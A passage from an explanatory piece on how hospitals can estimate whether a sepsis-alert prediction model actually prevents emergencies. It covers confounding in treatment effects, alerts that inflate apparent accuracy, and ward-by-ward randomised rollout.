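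which gives 20% + 40/200 = 40% in the example. To estimate the 40, the hospital compares how much good the treatment did before and after it introduced the model. Suppose that doctors used to treat 50 of every 1,000 patients, lowering their risk by 20 percentage points on average, and so prevented ten emergencies. They now treat 200 and lower the risk by 25 points, preventing 50. The model accounts for the difference of 40, provided nothing else led doctors to treat more people.

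Estimating the treatment's effect is the hard part, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, who may do worse than untreated ones even if the treatment helps. A hospital has to adjust for every such difference between treated and untreated patients, and it can't prove that it has found them all. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

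The emergency rate among patients without an alert needs no correction. In the table, 20 of these 800 patients had an emergency in either case, because the alerts didn't affect their care. A rise in this rate is a more reliable sign of a problem than a fall in correct alerts, though a sicker group of patients could also cause it.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt those orders, which then make the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced version 2, which suggests that the effect was small there.

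The most direct way to measure the effect of a model in use is to withhold its alerts from randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues note the ethical objection to this, which grows as staff come to depend on the alerts. A hospital can avoid much of the objection by introducing the model ward by ward in a random order. The wards still waiting provide a comparison for a few months, and nobody loses alerts they already relied on.
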